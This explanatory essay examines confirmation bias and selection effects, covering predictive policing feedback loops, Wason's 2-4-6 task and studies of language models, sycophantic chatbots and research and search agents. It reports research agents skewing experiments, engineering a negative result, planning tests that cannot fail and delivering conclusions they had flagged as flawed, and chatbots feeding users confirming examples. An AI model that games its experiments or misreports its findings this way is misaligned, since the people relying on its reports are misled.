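With no reports, the only solutions for unequal rates are 0 and 1. With equal weights and the Oakland rates, the busier area settles at 59.9% of the patrols, compared with a fair share of 56.7%. If patrols supply only 6% of all records, it settles at 57.1%. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports cannot remove the error entirely, and in their simulations PredPol still seemed prone to runaway feedback when it received many reports. But the objection is strong in the urn, at least, because a modest flow of records that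 do not depend on the patrols reduces the runaway to a small bias.

That leaves crimes that few people report. Lum, answering critics in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, concedes that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. She and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys offer an independent measure of it, and she notes that a National Institute of Justice forecasting contest had asked entrants to predict it from police records. She adds that reports have their own biases. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) examine this problem in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*. They accept that the studies of feedback have limited implications for models trained on victims' reports, but in their simulation of Bogotá such models still flagged too few hotspots in districts where victims seldom go to the police. This error can arise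 without a feedback loop, and weighting by the probability of a patrol would not correct it.

The best field evidence comes from Los Angeles. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three police divisions received a daily map of twenty boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time during their shifts. Each day was randomly assigned a map drawn by either an algorithm or a human analyst, and the officers did not know which. Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference between algorithm days and analyst days in the ethnic make-up of the people arrested. Officers made about twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's boxes as inside the analysts' boxes, but more crime occurred there, and the number of arrests per crime was the same or lower. Since the forecasts used reports of burglary and car theft, most of the extra arrests could not affect later forecasts.

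The trial cannot show whether a feedback loop builds up over the years, because both kinds of day shared the same divisions and history, and any slow drift in the records would have affected both. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't show whether arrests under the analysts' maps were fair to begin with. Patrols may also deter crime. At the usual amount of patrolling, reported crime fell by an average of 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts', though the estimates are too imprecise to show whether the two differ. Where patrols deter crime, a patrolled area produces fewer reports, and the next forecast should send officers elsewhere, so feedback corrects the allocation instead of inflating it.

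Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore, combining crimes reported by residents with crimes detected by patrols. In the runs with reporting, residents reported 40% of crimes, and each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting any crime there. The study compared PredPol with ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers to the places with the densest recent records. Both produced feedback. PredPol was fairer and more accurate on average, but its bias grew faster, and by the last day a hot-spot method that used a year of records detected a larger share of crime in six of the eight settings. In some settings the excess patrols went to white neighbourhoods. This fits the urn model, which amplifies any early lead in the records, whichever neighbourhood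 has it.

Some designers avoid the problem by forecasting crimes whose reporting depends less than most on whether police are nearby. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) reports a field trial in Pittsburgh that predicted serious offences of this kind.

### What became of the software

In June 2020, Santa Cruz, where PredPol had set up its business in 2012, became the first American city to ban predictive policing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Santa Cruz becomes the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing* (2020). Oakland's council banned it the following January, according to *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by the defence lawyers' association NACDL. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. Another supplier, SoundThinking, took over its engineers and customers but told The Markup that it had not bought the prediction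 code (*Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*, 2023). Forecasting by place has continued. SoundThinking sells a product that does this, and in February 2026 researchers at the University of South Florida began a pilot with the Sarasota police, according to 24 Канал's *Камери, алгоритми й поліція*.

The Markup also checked 23,631 predictions that the program had made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a crime that somebody later reported. Plainfield's officials said they had never used the predictions to direct patrols. If so, the loop could not have run there, because the predictions would not have changed where police went and recorded crime.

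### Choosing what to observe and choosing what to keep

The urn combines two kinds of selection that affect a learner quite differently. The first is choosing what to observe, because the officer picks an area before knowing whether a crime will turn up. The second is choosing what to keep, because the urn gains a ball only when the officer finds a crime, and other visits leave no record.

Only the second choice, which results to keep, makes the record misleading, because it changes what the results mean. If the department logged every visit, it would have 90 finds in 900 visits to A and 10 in 100 to B, and could see that both rates are 10%. It could keep sending nine patrols in ten to A and still learn B's rate, only more slowly. An agent that chooses what to observe can remain ignorant, and will if it stops looking altogether, like the two-option learner that quits, but the results it does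 collect keep their ordinary meaning.

A small example puts numbers on this. An agent receives independent reports about a claim. Each report says "yes" with probability 70% if the claim is true and 40% if it is false. The claim is false. The agent throws out two thirds of the "no" reports, perhaps because they strike it as unreliable, and keeps every "yes". For each 100 reports that come in:

| | "Yes" | "No" | Share of "yes" |
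|---|---|---|---|
| All reports, if the claim is true | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| All reports, if the claim is false | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Kept reports, if the claim is true | 70 | 10 | 87.5% |
| Kept reports, if the claim is false | 40 | 20 | 66.7% |

The agent's file therefore contains 66.7% "yes". If the agent treats the file as a full sample, it compares that figure with 70% and 40%, and the claim looks true. To measure how strongly, take the natural logarithm of the odds that the claim is true. Each report adds the logarithm of its probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Averaged over the kept reports, that comes to

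$$\tfrac{2}{3}\ln\frac{0.7}{0.4}+\tfrac{1}{3}\ln\frac{0.3}{0.6}\approx 0.373-0.231=0.142.$$

After 100 kept reports, the total is about 14.2. An agent that began at even odds now typically puts the odds at about 1.5 million to one in favour of the false claim. The figure varies widely by chance, but the odds favour the false claim in roughly 99 cases out of 100. Every report in the file is genuine, and the agent's calculations are correct for the sample it assumes it has.

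An agent that allows for its own discarding uses the lower half of the table. It compares 66.7% with 87.5% and 66.7%, and each kept report now adds on average

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\ln\frac{0.875}{0.667}+\tfrac{1}{3}\ln\frac{0.125}{0.333}\approx 0.181-0.327=-0.146.$$

The same 100 reports then give odds of about two million to one against the claim. The agent has still lost evidence by discarding reports, since the roughly 167 that originally came in would have given odds of tens of trillions to one. Counting each kept "no" three times, as Horvitz and Thompson's method would, also moves the agent toward the right conclusion, but it overstates the certainty by treating one report as three. Both corrections require the agent to know how much it discarded and of which kind.

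Discarding does less harm when it is light. If the agent drops fewer than about 46% of the "no" reports, even the naive calculation moves towards the truth, but too slowly. The danger grows when the amount of discarding depends on the belief. Suppose the agent dismisses a "no" with a probability equal to its current confidence in the claim, a crude model of someone who finds contrary reports less credible the surer they are. Above 46% confidence, the reports it keeps raise its confidence on average, and below 46% they lower it. An agent that starts undecided, at 50%, is already slightly on the wrong side of that threshold. It will end up nearly certain that the claim is true or nearly certain that it is false, depending largely on the first few reports.

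## Choosing which experiment to run

An agent that keeps every result and reads each one correctly can still hold on to a false belief if it runs only experiments that would come out the same way whether or not the belief is true. Psychologists have studied this habit in people since 1960, when Peter Wason published an experiment on it. He told 29 people that the triple 2-4-6 fitted a rule, and asked them to find the rule by proposing triples of their own. The experimenter said whether each triple fitted the rule, and the participants wrote down why they had chosen it. They could announce a rule at any time, and after a wrong announcement they continued until they found the rule, gave up, or reached the 45-minute limit.

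The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who thinks it is "numbers that go up by two" may try 8-10-12, then 20-22-24, and hear "yes" each time. But all such triples also increase, so testing more of them can't show that the guess is too narrow. Trying 1-2-10 would show it at once. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) recount in *Failing to Falsify* that only six of the 29 participants were right the first time they announced a rule, though 21 eventually found it.

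Wason compared how often people proposed triples that broke their current guess (incompatible tests) and triples that fitted it (compatible tests). The six people whose first announcement was right had run 1.79 incompatible tests for every compatible one, while the others had run 0.24. Among the others, those who were right on their second announcement had run 0.50 incompatible tests for every compatible one, and those who were wrong again had run 0.19.

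### When a positive test is a good test

Compatible tests are positive tests, meaning that the expected answer is "yes" if the current guess is true. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha replied to Wason in 1987 that running positive tests is not in itself a bias. Whether a positive test can expose a wrong guess depends on how the guess and the true rule overlap.

Suppose the numbers are whole numbers from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 possible triples. Six of these go up by two each time, 120 are increasing, and 125 contain only even numbers. The table shows how likely one randomly picked test is to refute a wrong guess. A negative test is a triple that doesn't fit the guess.

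| Guess | True rule | Chance that a positive test refutes the guess | Chance that a negative test refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up by two each time | Increasing | 0% | 11% |
| Increasing | Up by two each time | 95% | 0% |
| All even | Increasing | 92% | 13% |

Wason's game is like the top row, where the true rule is broader than the guess and positive tests are useless. If the rules are swapped, so that the guess is "increasing" and the true rule is "goes up by two", a positive test such as 1-2-3 almost always gets a "no". Negative tests are now useless, because a triple that doesn't increase can't go up by two. Where the rules only partly overlap, positive tests again do much better, because the true rule excludes most triples. Klayman and Ha showed that positive testing is close to the best way to gather information when the thing sought is fairly rare, according to *A Rational Analysis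 of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026).

The player doesn't know which row applies, so it makes sense to mix the two kinds of test. A negative test in this game also sacrifices no more reward than a positive one, whereas the two-option learner gave up expected reward each time it tried the option it doubted.

### Language models at the number game

Jhaveri and colleagues turned the game into a test for language models. A model sees one triple that fits a hidden rule, then alternates between guessing the rule and proposing a new triple, 45 times each. It is told whether each proposed triple fits but gets no feedback on its guesses, whereas Wason's participants were told when a rule they announced was wrong.

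Each starting triple fits four different rules. Given -1, -81, -91, for example, the hidden rule may be that all the numbers end in 1, that all are negative, that they descend, or that the last is the smallest. There were four groups of four rules, with five starting triples for each group. Every model played one episode for each pairing of a triple with one of its four rules, or 80 episodes in total. One language model judged whether a guess matched the hidden rule. Another turned each guess into a short program, so that software could check whether the next test was compatible with the guess. One of the researchers checked 200 decisions of each kind by hand, and at least 98.5% were right.

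Three of the study's eleven models are Qwen3 models that played both with and without "thinking", a mode in which the model writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering.

| Model | Thinking | Episodes solved | Incompatible tests per compatible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | no | 6% | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o | no | 11% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | no | 21% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-14B | no | 23% | 0.72 |
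| Qwen3-32B | no | 33% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | yes | 34% | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | yes | 35% | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-32B | yes | 41% | 0.14 |
| QwQ-32B | yes | 50% | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 73% | 0.66 |

Every model preferred compatible tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran about three for every two incompatible ones, and Qwen3-32B with thinking ran seven for every incompatible one. GPT-4o solved nine episodes, but in all nine its first guess, made before any test, was right, so its tests never led it to a rule.

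The scoring is generous, because an episode counts as solved if any guess is right, even if the model later abandons it. An unsolved episode is not always a case of entrenchment, since the model may have moved from one wrong guess to another. The study also did not track confidence over time. For 100 of Qwen3-8B's guesses, the researchers asked the model again ten times at the same point in the game. It gave the same rule in 82% of the repeats on average, so the guesses were fairly stable, but this doesn't show whether each "yes" made them more stable.

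Across models and prompts, a higher ratio of incompatible tests came with more solved episodes, and the relation was stronger among the thinking models. To check whether this was because some models happen to favour the kinds of rule in the test, Jhaveri and colleagues gave three Qwen3 models a list of possible rules, told them all were equally likely, and allowed only four tests. The correlation remained but was modest (rank correlation 0.34). The models solved between 69% and 79% of these episodes. This version of the game was easier, so the figures are not directly comparable with the table, but they suggest that much of the difficulty lies in thinking of the other rules at all.

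When Jhaveri and colleagues turned on thinking mode, all three Qwen3 models solved more episodes but ran fewer incompatible tests. Qwen3-14B went from solving 23% of episodes to 34%, while its incompatible-test ratio fell from 0.72 to 0.19. So the longer reasoning must have helped in some way other than increasing incompatible tests.

One of the study's sample exchanges suggests what that might be. The starting triple is 12, -36, -36 and the hidden rule is that all the numbers are even. The model guesses that the second and third numbers must be equal. It tries 2-4-4, gets a "yes" and repeats its guess, then does the same with 4-6-6. Both are positive tests, but so is 3-5-5, which would have gotten a "no" and refuted the guess. The model failed because it tested only even numbers, and the ratio doesn't measure that difference. A model that reasons for longer may choose better positive tests,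 or draw better conclusions from the answers.

The ratio is an imperfect measure of bias because, as Klayman and Ha pointed out, a positive test can also refute a guess. If the hidden rule is "descending" and the model guesses "the last number is the smallest", the triple 5-9-2 fits the guess but breaks the rule, so testing it shows that the guess is wrong. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge the objection but keep Wason's measure because their hidden rules are generally broad. However, the test rules vary greatly in breadth. About seven triples in eight contain an odd number, while only about one in 11,000 consists entirely of cubes.

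### Prompts and training that change the tests

A correlation doesn't show whether running more incompatible tests would help a given model, so Jhaveri and colleagues tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. With "Think-in-Opposites", the model picks one feature of the example and tests a triple that is opposite in that respect. With "Dual-Goal", the model looks for two rules at once, one for "DAX" triples, which fit the hidden rule, and one for "MED" triples, which are all the others. The feedback carries the same information as before, but a triple that would have received a "no" is now an example of a rule the model is trying to find.

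For the six thinking models, the share of solved episodes rose from 42% to 56%, averaged over the two instructions. Without thinking, the models solved 19% of episodes at baseline, 25% with Think-in-Opposites and 13% with Dual-Goal, and their ratios did not change significantly. Results also varied by type of rule. With Dual-Goal, Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of solved episodes rose from 40% to 93% on rules about positive and negative signs, but fell from 87% to 53% on rules about odd and even numbers.

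At least for the thinking models, this is good evidence that changing how a model tests its guesses helps it solve more episodes, but weaker evidence that the gain comes from incompatible tests. QwQ-32B solved 59% of episodes with Think-in-Opposites, up from 50%, though its ratio rose only from 0.36 to 0.37. Most of the thinking models also wrote longer reasoning under the new instructions, which may account for part of the gain.

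An instruction helps only while it is in the prompt, so Jhaveri and colleagues used distillation to train models to test this way without it. A teacher model played 1,600 training episodes with the Think-in-Opposites instruction, and a student model, given only the ordinary prompt, learned to imitate the teacher's choice of tests. The training data included the teacher's tests, even from episodes it never solved, but not its guesses.

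Qwen3-32B went from 41% to 64% after training on its own instructed tests, slightly better than the 61% it reached with the instruction in its prompt. Qwen3-8B went from 21% to 59% when the larger model taught it with the instruction. It reached 44% when the larger model taught it without the instruction, though its ratio did not change significantly. Much of what the smaller model learned was therefore something other than a tendency to choose incompatible tests.

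The researchers then gave the trained models a game from developmental psychology. Some objects are "blickets", which switch on a machine according to a hidden rule. The rule may require at least one blicket, all of them, or exactly one. The model places objects on the machine, sees whether it turns on, and has to name both the blickets and the rule. Training Qwen3-32B only on number triples raised its score from 57% to 77%, although putting the instruction in its prompt raised it to 86%. The trained versions of Qwen3-8B improved by only a few points, which could be due to chance.

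In mathematics the small model gained more. When a model answered a competition problem wrongly, the researchers told it so and let it try again, up to five times. The small model, Qwen3-8B, solved 33% of problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, before the training and 60% after it. On a harder set, it solved 30% before and 40% after. The larger model's gains were small and not statistically significant. Because the researchers told the models when they were wrong, the result concerns how readily a model tries a new approach after a correction. It doesn't show that the training helps a model discover by itself that it needs a new approach.

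The newest model in these experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro, dates from 2025. Its 2026 successors are much stronger at reasoning, so the success rates above are a poor guide to how well they would do.

### Examples that fit the guess

A player who proposes 8-10-12 and hears "yes" has no reason to prefer "even numbers going up by two" to "even numbers", because the answer would be "yes" under both rules. The player would have a reason to prefer the first rule if somebody else had supplied the triple as an example of the correct rule.

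A learner might guess that the rule for triples of numbers from 1 to 20 is "even numbers that go up by two" when the true rule is "all even". A thousand triples fit the true rule, but only eight fit the guess. If 8-10-12 is drawn at random from the triples that fit the rule, its probability is 1/8 under the guess and 1/1000 under the true rule. One such example therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the guess by 125, and a second raises the factor to more than 15,000. But if the person supplying the examples picks only triples that fit both the guess and the true rule, they choose from the same eight triples whichever rule is true, and the correct factor is 1. A learner who doesn't know how the examples were picked, and treats them as random draws, becomes nearly certain of a false rule even though the examples don't favour either rule.

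Batista and Griffiths argue that sycophantic chatbots, which tend to agree with their users, have this effect on people. In their model, a person sees some initial data $d_0$ and forms beliefs $p(h\mid d_0)$ about the possible hypotheses. The person then tells the chatbot one hypothesis, $h^*$, picked with a probability equal to the belief in it. The chatbot replies with an example $d_1$ that it draws as if $h^*$ were true, and the person updates by Bayes' rule, taking the example for an independent fact. Averaged over all the hypotheses the person might name and all the examples the chatbot might give, the new belief in $h$ is

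$$\sum_{d_1}\frac{p(d_1\mid h)\,p(h\mid d_0)}{\sum_{h'}p(d_1\mid h')\,p(h'\mid d_0)}\;\sum_{h^*}p(d_1\mid h^*)\,p(h^*\mid d_0)\;=\;p(h\mid d_0).$$

The last sum on the left equals the denominator, so the two cancel, leaving $p(h\mid d_0)$ times the sum of $p(d_1\mid h)$ over all examples. That sum is 1, so the average belief in $h$ after the conversation equals the belief before it.

Suppose the initial data leave everybody 70% sure of a false rule and 30% sure of the true one. Seven people in ten name the false rule, keep receiving examples that fit it, and become almost certain of it. The other three become almost certain of the true rule. The average belief in the false rule is still 70%, but nearly everyone is now convinced of one rule or the other. If people instead always named the rule they thought most likely, which seems at least as realistic, all ten would end up convinced of the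 false one. A chatbot that ignored $h^*$ and drew its examples from the true rule would eventually lead all ten to the truth.

All of this can happen to an unbiased person who misjudges how the chatbot picked the examples. It is the same mistake as treating a filtered set of reports as complete, except that here the chatbot does the filtering.

To test the prediction, Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people online for a version of Wason's game in which the true rule was "all three numbers are even". The players did not propose triples. In each of three rounds they saw one, stated their guess, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. The first triple was always 2-4-6, and a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 presented the other two. The researchers varied its instructions:

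| Triples the chatbot presented | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | -56.8 |
| Fitting the rule but breaking the player's guess | 14.1% | -20.6 |
| Fitting both the rule and the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| The chatbot's own choice, without instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth group the chatbot had instructions to praise the players' thinking but none about the triples, and 11.8% found the rule.

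The uninstructed chatbot affected people much as the deliberately confirming one did. Players who saw random triples found the rule five times as often as those with the uninstructed chatbot. The rule was found by 8.4% of players with confirming triples and 14.1% with disconfirming ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The results on confidence are the clearest. This experiment, unlike the one with language models, measured confidence in wrong answers twice. Among the players who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with confirming triples and fell by 15.8 with disconfirming ones.

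Random triples probably worked better than disconfirming ones because they rule out several wrong ideas at once. A player who expects steps of two may see 2-8-14 and switch to "steps of equal size" or "increasing", but a random triple such as 14-4-10 rules out all three. Even so, about seven in ten players who saw random triples did not find the rule, though most of them learned that their ideas were wrong.

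The game was short and had low stakes, so the size of these effects may not carry over to beliefs that people care about. Also, 16% of players in the random group dropped out before giving a final rating, compared with 2% in the confirming group. In the experiment, people were the learners and the AI system chose the evidence, but the Bayesian argument applies equally to a software agent that includes its guess in a request and treats the results as an independent sample. Search agents that start from a wrong hypothesis can do this.

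### Research agents that design their own studies

In the number game, a computer program answers each test and the player can't influence the result. An agent that carries out a whole research project has far more freedom. It chooses the hypothesis, builds or finds the data, sets the standard for success and writes the conclusion. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined what agents do with that freedom by turning published papers into 100 research tasks in seven scientific fields. Each task described what was known and what was unresolved, but left out the paper's answer. Eight agents, each combining a language model with the software around it, attempted every task, for a total of 800 runs. Most used models from 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

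Experts read a sample of the runs and listed 45 kinds of failure. An automated judge with access to each run's code, data, logs and final report then checked every run for all 45. It found 12,712 instances, or about 16 per run. This count depends heavily on how strict the judge was. On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, the judge agreed well with them overall (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but Fei and colleagues don't break this down by kind of failure.

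Fei and colleagues define confirmation bias as attending only to favourable data while ignoring failed checks and counter-evidence. They count two similar failures separately. In 60.8% of runs the agent acknowledged contrary evidence during its analysis and then ignored it in its conclusions, and in 39.2% it skewed the experiment or the analysis towards an outcome fixed in advance. They do not discuss the rate of confirmation bias itself, but it belongs to a group of 13 failures that together account for 33.5% of all instances. Subtracting the seven whose rates they do discuss leaves roughly 880 instances, in 800 runs, for confirmation bias and five other failures combined, so confirmation bias was probably less common than ignored counter-evidence.

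One example comes from a project on detecting slip from sensor signals, run with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The agent generated artificial data, trained several models to recognise slip, and reported that the hypothesis was refuted because no model got more than 85% right. But accuracy had reached 100% in an earlier version of the experiment. The slip signals in that version had an amplitude of 0.4 to 1.2, while those in the final version had an amplitude of about 0.15 and a good deal of noise. In its discussion, the agent called it plausible that its data were harder to classify than real data, then dismissed the idea with three arguments that didn't address how hard the data were.

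Fei and colleagues conclude that the agent had engineered the negative result. The agent may have had a better reason for the change, since a task on which a model scores 100% may well be too easy to be worth studying. But the two versions together show that the score depended on the amplitude the agent had picked, so they could not refute a claim about slip detection in general. The case also shows that confirmation bias need not favour the original hypothesis, because the agent protected the belief that the hypothesis had failed. It selected its evidence both when it set the amplitude and when it left the 100% score out of its verdict.

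In other runs, the agent acted more like Wason's players and planned a test that its hypothesis could not fail. The judge found this in 44.6% of runs. In one, the agent hypothesized that research combining three technologies was only just emerging. It said it would drop this hypothesis if more than half of the papers it had collected already combined all three and the field had a mature core. It found that about 0.67% of the papers combined all three, but the way it had defined its search terms made a share above 50% impossible. In 52.5% of runs, the experiment did not test the stated hypothesis.

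In 82.5% of runs, the agent found a serious problem when reviewing its own work but delivered its conclusion unrevised. One agent reported that a simple forecasting model had beaten a neural network by 22.4%, although the network had hardly learned anything, and the agent called this headline finding "uninterpretable" in its own review. Under the definition of belief used here, it is hard to say that the agent believed the finding, because it asserted it in one part of its report and rejected it in another. A reader who stops at the abstract, or a later agent that starts from it, will see only the claim.

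Fei and colleagues suggest that the surrounding software could prevent this by withholding a report until the agent has changed either the result or the claim. They did not test the idea, and they point out that it would not help when an agent has never considered a second hypothesis, because the record then contains nothing to compare with the first. Asking for an alternative before the experiment begins might help in that case. The Think-in-Opposites instruction does this on a small scale, but Jhaveri and colleagues tried it only on games and mathematics problems.

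## Search agents that decide which pages to open

An agent that searches for an answer can miss contrary evidence in more ways than a player of the number game can. It writes its own queries, picks which results to open and decides when it has read enough. An agent that gives a wrong answer may never have found the page that contradicts that answer, may have seen the page in the results without opening it, or may have read it and kept its answer. The final answer alone doesn't show which of these happened, so Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, logged each query, the results it returned and the pages the agent opened.

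The researchers built 1,000 small fictional worlds so that no model could know the answers from its training. Each world has a question and 19 to 29 documents, most of them only a sentence or two long. One question asks who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. The correct answer is Dagny Vantiel, which three first-hand records from the time support. Three later records credit Maren Corvane, and the remaining documents are irrelevant. At each step, the agent can either search, which returns titles and snippets of about nine words for at most three documents, or open one document in full. After eight steps it must answer. Because a program wrote every document to support a particular answer or none, the researchers could tell from the log what evidence an agent had found and opened.

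Ten models took part, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol and the faster GPT-5.6 Luna from OpenAI, Qwen3-Next from Alibaba and MiniMax M2.5. Each model worked through the same worlds under paired conditions that differed in one respect: the order of the search results, the record of earlier work, or a hypothesis from the user.

### The page at the top of the results

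One question in the experiment on order is who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. The first search returns three documents. One names Ines Ashdown, who is the right answer, another names Maren Morrow, and the third is irrelevant. Xiao and Yu changed only the order of the first two. The agent had three steps, enough to search once and open both.

Putting the wrong document first raised the rate of wrong answers in nine of the ten models, by between 7.6 percentage points (GLM-5) and 66 points (MiniMax M2.5). The tenth, Claude Fable 5, returned so many empty responses that the effect could be anywhere from a fall of 8.5 points to a rise of 28.5. The researchers also removed the search tools and put the full text of all five relevant documents into the prompt. Moving a wrong document to the front then had no detected effect on any model except Qwen3-Next, whose rate of wrong answers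 rose by 7.5 points.

The two conditions can also differ in how much evidence the model sees. Three of the five documents support the right answer, so a model that has all five can count them. An agent that opens one document from each side has only two conflicting, unsupported assertions, and their order may break the tie. Many agents declined to choose, which is reasonable in such a tie, and the study does not count this as a wrong answer. GLM-5 declined in 89% of trials, which helps explain its small effect.

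The logs show that the two models went wrong in different ways. With the wrong document on top, Opus 5 opened the correct one in only 58 of 200 trials. It never gave the wrong answer in those 58 trials but did in 43% of the rest, so it would have done better by reading one more page. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the correct document in 193 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 69% of them.

### Ten steps into a dead end

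In another set of worlds, agents have to follow a longer chain of documents. To find out which organization the curator of the Norwick Trials founded, an agent has to go from the event to a delegation, then to the delegation's leader, Dagny Hollman, and then to Cobalt Laboratories. A second trail, unrelated to the answer, leads through the organizing committee to Ilsa Kalvane and a firm called Meridian Analytics. Xiao and Yu gave some agents a fabricated record of ten searches along this second trail and asked them to continue. Other agents started with no record, or with a neutral one of the same form and length about unrelated documents. Xiao and Yu counted an agent as having changed strategy if at least one of its own searches returned mostly documents from the first trail.

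Qwen3-Next found the productive trail in every world when it started fresh, in 87% of worlds with the neutral record, and in 23.5% with the dead end. The long context alone therefore lowered its success rate by 13 points, and the content of the dead end lowered it by another 63.5. The content of the dead end had a much smaller effect on the other models, lowering the rate by 3.6 to 17.4 points for seven of them and not at all for MiniMax M2.5.

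Xiao and Yu call this the sunk-cost experiment, after the human tendency to continue a failing project because of what one has already put into it. Whether the prompt attributed the earlier searches to the agent or to a previous assistant made no detected difference. If sunk cost were the cause, the agent should have stuck more firmly to its own work. A simpler explanation may be that the record of earlier searches fills the context with names from the wrong trail, and the model uses them in its next query.

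The fabricated record may also exaggerate the problem. In another version, the agents did all the work themselves, while the search tool steered their first five searches towards the dead end. Qwen3-Next reached a sixth search in only 25 of 200 worlds but changed strategy in 24 of those, so stopping early did more harm than persistence in this version.

### Not found, not opened or not believed

In the third experiment, the question includes an extra sentence in which the user names the wrong candidate, says they are unsure and asks the agent to check. In the table, counter-evidence means a document that supports the correct answer. The arrows show the change from trials without the user's hypothesis to trials with it.

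| Model | Loss of accuracy (points) | Found counter-evidence | Opened counter-evidence | Wrong answer after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76% → 21% | 76% → 21% | 19% → 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 76% → 35% | 76% → 33% | 1% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 76% → 66% | 58% → 26% | 2% → 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 76% → 75% | 75% → 68% | 23% → 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 76% → 75% | 76% → 74% | 1% → 25% |
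| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75% → 75% | 75% → 74% | 5% → 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none detected | 76% → 76% | 74% → 75% | 0% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | none detected | 80% → 81% | 77% → 78% | 1% → 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | none detected | 77% → 79% | 77% → 77% | 0% → 0% |

The two GPT models mostly failed to find the counter-evidence. The share of Luna's queries that contained the wrong candidate's name rose from 14% without a hypothesis to 79% with one, and Sol's rose from 15% to 68%. Such a query is a positive test, like proposing 8-10-12 in the 2-4-6 task. A search for "Maren Corvane" and the Tables brings up the later records that credit Corvane, which exist whether or not they are right. When the models did open a document from the other side, they seldom gave the wrong answer.

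Qwen3-Next still had counter-evidence in its results about two thirds of the time, but opened it in only a quarter of the trials. GLM-5 and Haiku 4.5 opened it about as often as before, but followed the user's suggestion more often. MiniMax M2.5 opened it slightly less often, and gave the wrong answer in nearly half of the trials where it opened it. The figures in the last column may not be directly comparable between conditions, because the trials in which a model opened the counter-evidence may involve different worlds.

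The study detected no loss of accuracy in three of the Claude models. Opus 5 put the suggested name into more of its queries, 29% compared with 16%, and its results favoured the wrong candidate more. But it kept searching until it had found evidence for the other side about as often as before. A hypothesis can therefore bias an agent's search without preventing it from reaching the right answer.

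The search tool may have caused part of the damage to the GPT models. It ranks documents by the words they share with the query, so a query that contains "Corvane" favours documents that contain "Corvane". A search engine that matches by meaning might return documents from both sides. This experiment can't distinguish a preference for confirming evidence from a habit of repeating the user's words.

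The user's authority is another possible cause. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (Kim and Torr, 2025) reworded factual questions and found that leading questions affect answers even when the model doesn't search. For example, asking which health risks science has proven for the food additive MSG invites a different answer from asking which studies confirm that MSG is safe. Some of Xiao and Yu's agents may likewise have treated the user as reliable or favored answers the user would like. Accuracy rose by 2 to 30.5 points when the user named the correct candidate, so following the user is a harmful habit only if the user is often wrong.

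In the condition most relevant to whether agents mislead themselves, the user suggested nothing and the agent had to state its own hypothesis before searching. Accuracy changed by between -6.0 and +9.5 points, and the only detectable change was an improvement, for GLM-5. This is evidence that committing to a guess does little harm. But the study used an invented world, where a model has no grounds for its first guess and may drop it easily. A guess based on something the model learned in training could be harder to give up. The agents also stated their confidence in each answer, but the study's measures leave this out, so they don't show whether a wrong hypothesis made agents more confident in wrong answers.

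### Telling the agent to look for the other side

An obvious remedy is to ask the agent for counter-evidence. Xiao and Yu tried two instructions on six of the models, again with the user suggesting the wrong hypothesis. The first was to search for evidence against the agent's leading hypothesis before answering. The second was to open at least one source for each candidate the agent had seen. All figures are changes in percentage points.

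| Model | Found counter-evidence (first instruction) | Opened it (first instruction) | Accuracy (first instruction) | Accuracy (second instruction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| GLM-5 | 0.0 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +35.0 | +34.0 | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | +9.5 | +22.5 | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | +0.5 | -1.0 | -2.0 |
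| MiniMax M2.5 | +0.5 | +7.0 | -10.5 | -12.5 |

The first instruction removed nearly all of the damage for Sol. Sol hadn't been finding the counter-evidence, but when the instruction made it look, it believed what it read. The second instruction did less, probably because it covers only the candidates an agent has already seen. If an agent's searches have turned up only Corvane, it has no other candidate to read about.

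GLM-5 gained 30 points, although it opened counter-evidence hardly more often than before. It was already opening these documents, so the instruction must have changed how it used them.

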